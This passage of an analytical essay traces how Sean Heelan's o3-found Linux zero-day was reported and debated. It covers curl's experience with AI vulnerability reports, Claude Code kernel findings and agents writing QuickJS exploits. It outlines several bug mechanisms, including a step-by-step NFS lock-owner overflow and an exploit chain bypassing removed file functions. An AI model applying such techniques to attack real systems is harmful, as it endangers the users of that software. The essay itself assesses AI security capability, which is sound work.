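One of these was the first that curl had rated high in severity since October 2023. Like Heelan's two bugs, it was a use-after-free. A malicious server could interrupt an upload so that curl kept a pointer to memory it had released. In rare conditions, the server could then fill that memory with its own instructions. Luna Tong of Anthropic found the bug with the company's OSS Scanner, a service that searches open-source projects for vulnerabilities. Stenberg praised the report, which came with a complete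 environment for reproducing the attack, and the team confirmed the bug within hours. Heelan's report on the logoff bug had no such demonstration. The Mythos scan in May had found no memory-safety vulnerabilities in curl, so it missed this bug if the bug was already there.

Also in October, curl published the results of its long collaboration with Aisle, whose engineers had found 35 of curl's published vulnerabilities, more than any other group or person. By then, Stenberg was tired of people telling him to "ignore the slop". In a post with that title, he replied that the invented reports had practically disappeared in the spring, and that ignoring real vulnerabilities because AI had found them would leave curl's users exposed. All of the hundreds of reports from the previous few months had involved AI to some extent. Many included a working demonstration of the bug, which used to be difficult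 to produce and now took "a prompt or two".

The maintainers nevertheless could not keep up with the reports, which were mostly accurate. From 26 October, the project asked people to report vulnerabilities of low or medium severity in public, so that outsiders could help assess and fix them. Stenberg accepted that this would give attackers a little more time to exploit those bugs before users received the fix.

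On 5 November, OSS Scanner sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once. The curl team accepted five, all of low severity. It classified 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs. The remaining report was completely wrong, and its suggested change would have created the vulnerability it described. The table compares these results with the earlier ones.

| | Reports or claims | Vulnerabilities | Ordinary bugs | Neither |
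|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 on the Kerberos bug, Heelan's smaller experiment | 36 | 8, all the same one | none counted | 28 |
| Everything sent to curl, January to 9 May 2025 | 32 | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| Mythos on curl, May 2026 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| OSS Scanner on curl, November 2026 | 45 | 5 | 36 | 4 |

Vulnerabilities made up 11 per cent of OSS Scanner's claims, which is below curl's rate before 2025. But 91 per cent of its claims pointed to a real fault, compared with 38 per cent of the reports in early 2025. The comparison isn't exact, because OSS Scanner's figures cover a single scanner while the others cover everything people sent in, and curl had also become stricter about what it called a vulnerability. Stenberg considered the reports high quality but "way too eager" to call bugs vulnerabilities. He thought curl might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed so trivial.

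Some of the patches that came with the findings were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to work through an overlong report and write the fix. Eleven of the bugs were still unfixed when Stenberg published the results. In May 2025, filtering out false reports was enough to set Heelan apart from the people flooding curl with them, but it would have removed only four of these 45 findings.

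## What did people concerned with AI risk take from the post?

While maintainers worried about how much work AI reports made for them, people concerned with AI risk cared more about what a model could do without an expert, since unskilled attackers could then use it to do the same. Heelan's post is limited evidence on this, because Heelan is an expert and he set up the search and judged the output. But many people learned of the result from retellings that left out most of his part.

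### How the claim grew

Heelan claimed only that, as far as he knew, his post was the first public discussion of a language model finding a vulnerability "of that nature", meaning one that depends on how concurrent connections share an object. Willison quoted the claim in full on 24 May 2025, two days after the post appeared.

A day later, a Telegram message described the find as one of the first times a language model had "independently identified" a complex kernel flaw. It also called the bug critical, which Heelan had not. GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, lists the message under the bug's catalogue number and labels it a published proof of concept, although Heelan's post contains none.

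Beebom's *OpenAI’s o3 AI Found a Zero-Day Vulnerability in the Linux Kernel* dropped both of Heelan's caveats and called this the first time an AI model had discovered a security flaw in a complex software system like Linux. TWiT's *AI Discovers Linux Zero-Day*, which is labeled "AI-created, human-edited" and misspells Heelan's name, called the achievement "unprecedented". The Cyber Express' headline, *AI Finds What Humans Missed*, was more defensible because people had missed the bug, though a person also had to pick the correct report out of o3's output.

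On Hacker News, one commenter challenged the idea that Heelan's result was a first by linking to two Google announcements from late 2024. In one, Google said its Big Sleep agent had found an unknown memory flaw in SQLite, a widely used database engine. The other covered fuzzing in which language models wrote the test code and a conventional fuzzer found the bugs, including one in OpenSSL. Heelan answered by quoting his original sentence. He meant a bug that arises from concurrent access to shared resources in a non-trivial amount of code, and he considered this "an interesting marker of LLM progress".

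Google's discoveries don't contradict Heelan's claim, because neither the SQLite flaw nor the OpenSSL one was of the kind his claim covers. They do contradict Beebom's version, unless "like the Linux kernel" means only other operating-system kernels.

The strongest reading of the post appeared on LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss AI risk. One user encouraged people with relevant skills to look into o3's hacking abilities, but thought it was not yet good enough to find zero-days by itself. Another replied that o3 was "famously good enough to find zero days by itself". The reply drew thanks and no objection, but the first user was closer to the truth, because Heelan had chosen the code, told o3 what type of bug to look for and recognised the one report that mattered.

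Heelan's own wording may have contributed to the confusion. The title is "How I used o3", but a later heading reads "o3 finds a 0-day". Heelan also stressed at the start that he had used no scaffolding, agentic frameworks or tools, which a reader could easily take to mean that o3 needed little help. In practice, Heelan himself had to do work that such software might have done, including sorting the reports.

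Ryan, the reader who objected to the word "reason", gave o3 too little credit. He told Heelan that "technically, you discovered" the bug while reviewing the model's false positives. But Heelan had not known about the bug, and o3's report explained how it worked. It would be more accurate to say that o3 found the bug and Heelan recognized that its report was correct.

### Who gains from cheaper searches?

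In the Hacker News thread *I used o3 to find a remote zeroday*, martinald called this the biggest short-term "alignment problem" with language models. tekacs was right to question the label, because alignment usually means getting an AI system to do what people intend, and o3 had done what Heelan asked. martinald was worried about misuse. They had recently used language models to find a "pretty serious" vulnerability in a niche open-source server with virtually no effort, and they feared there was a "huge long tail" of software that attackers had never thought worth searching by hand.

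This argument requires only that a search become cheap enough to be worth running on an obscure target, not that models be better than experts. ksmbd itself was far from the most popular way to share files from Linux, and logifail asked in the same thread who was using it in production. Beebom's remark that Linux runs on millions of servers is therefore misleading about how many machines were exposed. An attacker also needs a way to exploit the bug, and Heelan had not shown that o3 could provide one.

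tekacs answered that developers could run the same searches on their own code and fix the bugs first. Legend2440 suggested making a scan part of the approval process for each change, or scanning every build. This is a good answer for a project with active developers. It is much weaker for martinald's niche server, because software that nobody bothers to attack may also have nobody to scan it.

Steve Gibson made a more ambitious version of the defenders' case in *AI Vulnerability Hunting* (2025), an episode of the long-running security podcast Security Now! recorded on 3 June. Gibson read most of Heelan's post aloud and told listeners to take it seriously because of Heelan's background. When co-host Leo Laporte pointed out that "the bad guys" could use AI too, Gibson said he had also worried about this at first, but then realised that defenders have an advantage because they can finish searching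 before they release software. He expected AI eventually to do "a perfect job" of checking code before release, leaving attackers nothing to find, but acknowledged that "we're not there yet".

Heelan's figures show how far from perfect a scan with o3 would have been. Suppose a defender and an attacker each run a model 100 times on the same code, and each run has a 1 per cent chance of finding a particular bug. That was o3's rate for the Kerberos bug in the larger experiment. If the runs are independent and both sides judge every report correctly:

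- The defender misses the bug 37 per cent of the time.
- The attacker finds it 63 per cent of the time.
- The attacker therefore finds a bug that the defender missed about 23 per cent of the time (0.37 × 0.63).

With 500 runs, the defender would reduce that last figure to about 0.4 per cent. An imperfect scan can therefore still be useful, but the defender may have to do many more runs than the attacker and read many more false reports.

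The calculation also assumes that both sides use the same model, but an attacker can wait for a better one. If a later model finds the bug in 8 per cent of its runs, 100 runs will almost certainly find it, and the attacker gets nearly all of the 37 per cent that the defender missed. Scanning before release protects software against the models available at the time. Developers would have to keep scanning as models improve, and users would have to install the fixes.

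A Hacker News commenter made a related point about software already in use. They agreed that the two sides would eventually reach "a steady state", but thought attackers would have "a huge advantage" in the short to medium term. Gibson's argument doesn't really address this, because it is too late to scan that software before release. Later evidence also suggests that fixing bugs is slower than finding them. When Anthropic described the vulnerabilities its Mythos Preview model had found, it said over 99 per cent were still unpatched. Attackers did not have access to that model, so this doesn't show that they were taking advantage of the delay, but defenders who find a bug first still need time to fix it.

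Another Hacker News commenter doubted that restrictions on models would help, arguing that they would not affect government agencies and that everyone else would switch to unrestricted models. The commenter predicted an arms race, "probably sooner than expected". The post offers little evidence either way, because Heelan used a commercial model for a legitimate purpose.

Gibson also suggested that listeners without the skills of a top hacker might use language models to find bugs and earn some bounty money. Four weeks earlier, Stenberg had threatened to ban people who sent curl unchecked AI reports. Beginners are the least able to check such reports, though Gibson did not tell listeners to skip that step. His suggestion would have helped defenders only if those listeners could tell a real bug from a convincing false one.

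### Did the post become formal evidence?

The International AI Safety Report assesses AI capabilities and risks. Its October 2025 update does not cite Heelan's post among its 168 references, even though it came out five months after his experiment and has a section on cyber offence and defence.

The update does state that AI systems can discover and patch exploitable flaws and can compete with top human teams in hacking competitions. It cites six references for this, including a benchmark of known web vulnerabilities, research on hacking competitions, a 2024 UK government evaluation and the results of the AI Cyber Challenge run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. One system in that challenge identified 77 per cent of the vulnerabilities the organisers had planted. These findings support some of the same conclusions as Heelan's post, but they are not responses to it.

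One reference list cannot show that AI-risk specialists in general ignored the post, but it is a reason not to assume that official warnings about AI hacking in 2025 relied on it. The responses that clearly refer to Heelan's result are mostly informal, such as the LessWrong exchange and the arguments on Hacker News.

A single blog post about one unexploited bug would also have been weak support for a general claim about AI and cybersecurity. DARPA's contest used planted bugs, so it could measure how many of them a system missed. Heelan could measure misses only for the Kerberos bug, because nobody knows how many other bugs were in the code. But his experiment used real software and turned up a bug that nobody had planted.

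Heelan took up this difference in January 2026, in his post on the industrialisation of exploit generation. He argued that hacking competitions, synthetic data and old vulnerabilities "just aren't that informative" about whether models can find and exploit zero-days in hard targets. He urged AI companies and government AI security institutes to test models on software such as Linux and Firefox, and to publish how many tokens they used and how many exploits they got. He wrote that even a result of zero exploits would be useful if the number of tokens was very large. This advice to people who assess AI risk was much more direct than anything in the o3 post.

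### How it looks as a forecast

Heelan predicted in May 2025 that the ratio of false positives to true positives was "only going to get better". Less than a year later, Nicholas Carlini, a research scientist at Anthropic, gave a talk about vulnerabilities he had found in the Linux kernel with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Michael Lynch's account of the talk, *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years*, describes the script that pointed the agent at one source file after another.

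The bug in the title is in the kernel's server for NFS, another protocol for sharing files. It works like this:

1. One client locks a file and gives a 1,024-byte name for the lock's owner, which is unusually long but allowed.
2. A second client asks for the same lock, and the server refuses.
3. The refusal includes the first owner's name, which brings the message to 1,056 bytes.
4. The server copies the message into a space of only 112 bytes, overwriting the memory beyond it with data that the attacker chose.

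As with the logoff bug, an auditor has to think about what two clients can do together. But Carlini needed much less preparation than Heelan. He did not explain the protocol or name a type of bug, and his script covered the whole kernel.

Lynch counted five kernel vulnerabilities that Carlini had fixed or reported. Two were in ksmbd, and one of those was another use-after-free. Heelan's audit, o3's runs and Doyensec's fuzzing had all missed it, unless a later change introduced it. That is a good reason to doubt that even several scans will find every bug an attacker could.

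Carlini also had several hundred crashes that he had not had time to check, and he refused to send the kernel's developers "potential slop". So human review was still a bottleneck in 2026. But a crash is better evidence than the written arguments o3 produced, and false positives seem to have become less common. About 78 per cent of o3's reports in the smaller experiment were false. InfoQ's *Claude Code Used to Find Remotely Exploitable Linux Kernel Vulnerability* (2026) reports that Lynch put the false positive rate below 20 per cent in his similar work with Claude Opus 4.6, the model Carlini used. Lynch's figure is an informal estimate on different code, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

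Better models explain part of the change. Carlini tried to repeat the work with two Anthropic models that were six and eight months old, and they found only a small fraction of the bugs. People had also changed how they used models. *The AIpocalypse or how LLM-based exploitation is the new normal* (2026) describes the typical 2025 method as telling a chatbot to find bugs in a file and write a report. This sometimes worked very well but mostly produced slop, whereas newer agents can test an idea and use the result to improve it. Heelan used the earlier method, although he filtered out the slop himself.

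Heelan told readers to start paying close attention. Within a year, in April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview rather than release it to the public, citing a major leap in its ability to find and exploit vulnerabilities. The restriction is evidence only of what Anthropic believed about its model, and outsiders disagreed about how large the leap was.

*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, a LessWrong post by a security tester, reviews three of the sceptics' arguments: AISLE had shown that cheaper models could identify the same bugs, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed comparably on benchmarks, and Mythos had found only one low-severity vulnerability in curl. The author accepted the curl result but did not consider it decisive, because Firefox's developers and the security company Palo Alto Networks had reported the opposite. The AISLE argument raises the same problem as Heelan's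 smaller experiment, since recognising a bug in code that someone has already selected is easier than finding it in a whole project.

### What Heelan did next

Heelan promised a post on how o3 performed across all the bugs he had found in ksmbd. He also said he would report whether his system prompt helped, once he had run enough tests, and he told a reader that new experiments would include Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and the latest Claude models. None of these results seems to have appeared on his blog. The o3 figures still rest mainly on a single known bug, and they don't show whether o3 was better at finding this bug than other bugs.

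In a January 2026 post, Heelan described giving agents built on Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 a zero-day in QuickJS, a small program for running JavaScript, and asking them to write exploits under various restrictions. They produced more than 40 different exploits across six scenarios. GPT-5.2 succeeded in all six and Opus 4.5 in four. Most of the challenges took less than an hour, and a full run of 30 million tokens with Opus 4.5 cost about $30.

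In the hardest scenario, GPT-5.2 had to write a file to disk from a version of QuickJS from which Heelan had removed all file-access functions. Several other protections blocked the usual techniques. The agent chained seven function calls through code that runs when a program exits, which took just over three hours and cost about $50. An automatic test could check whether each exploit worked, so Heelan did not have to judge many written reports as he had with o3.

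Heelan had also begun to describe the discovery differently. He wrote that he had found the QuickJS bug, then corrected himself: "my Opus 4.5 vulnerability discovery agent found it". The LessWrong commenter's "by itself" would have fit this agent better than o3, although Heelan had still built the agent.

heise's *AI and Security*, from the German technology publisher, contrasted the study favourably with "Trust me, bro" reports of AI-assisted attacks by Chinese hackers, because Heelan had documented the work and released the prompts and tools. He was also open about its limits. QuickJS is at least ten times smaller and simpler than the JavaScript engines in Chrome and Firefox, and the agents used known gaps in the protections rather than inventing new ways to break them.

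Even so, the results led Heelan to his forecast about computing budgets, which was very different from his reassurance to experts in May 2025. *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* (2026) goes further, predicting that a large share, perhaps most, of important vulnerability research will consist of pointing an agent at source code and asking for zero-days.

Heelan was less sure about the rest of an attack. An agent can fail thousands of times while writing an exploit on its own computer, but one mistake inside a victim's network may alert the defenders and end the operation. He compared this to running a company's live systems, where an agent might delete a database it cannot restore. Heelan wrote that if companies began selling agents that could run those systems without people, it would be a sign that similar models could also carry out more of an intrusion.
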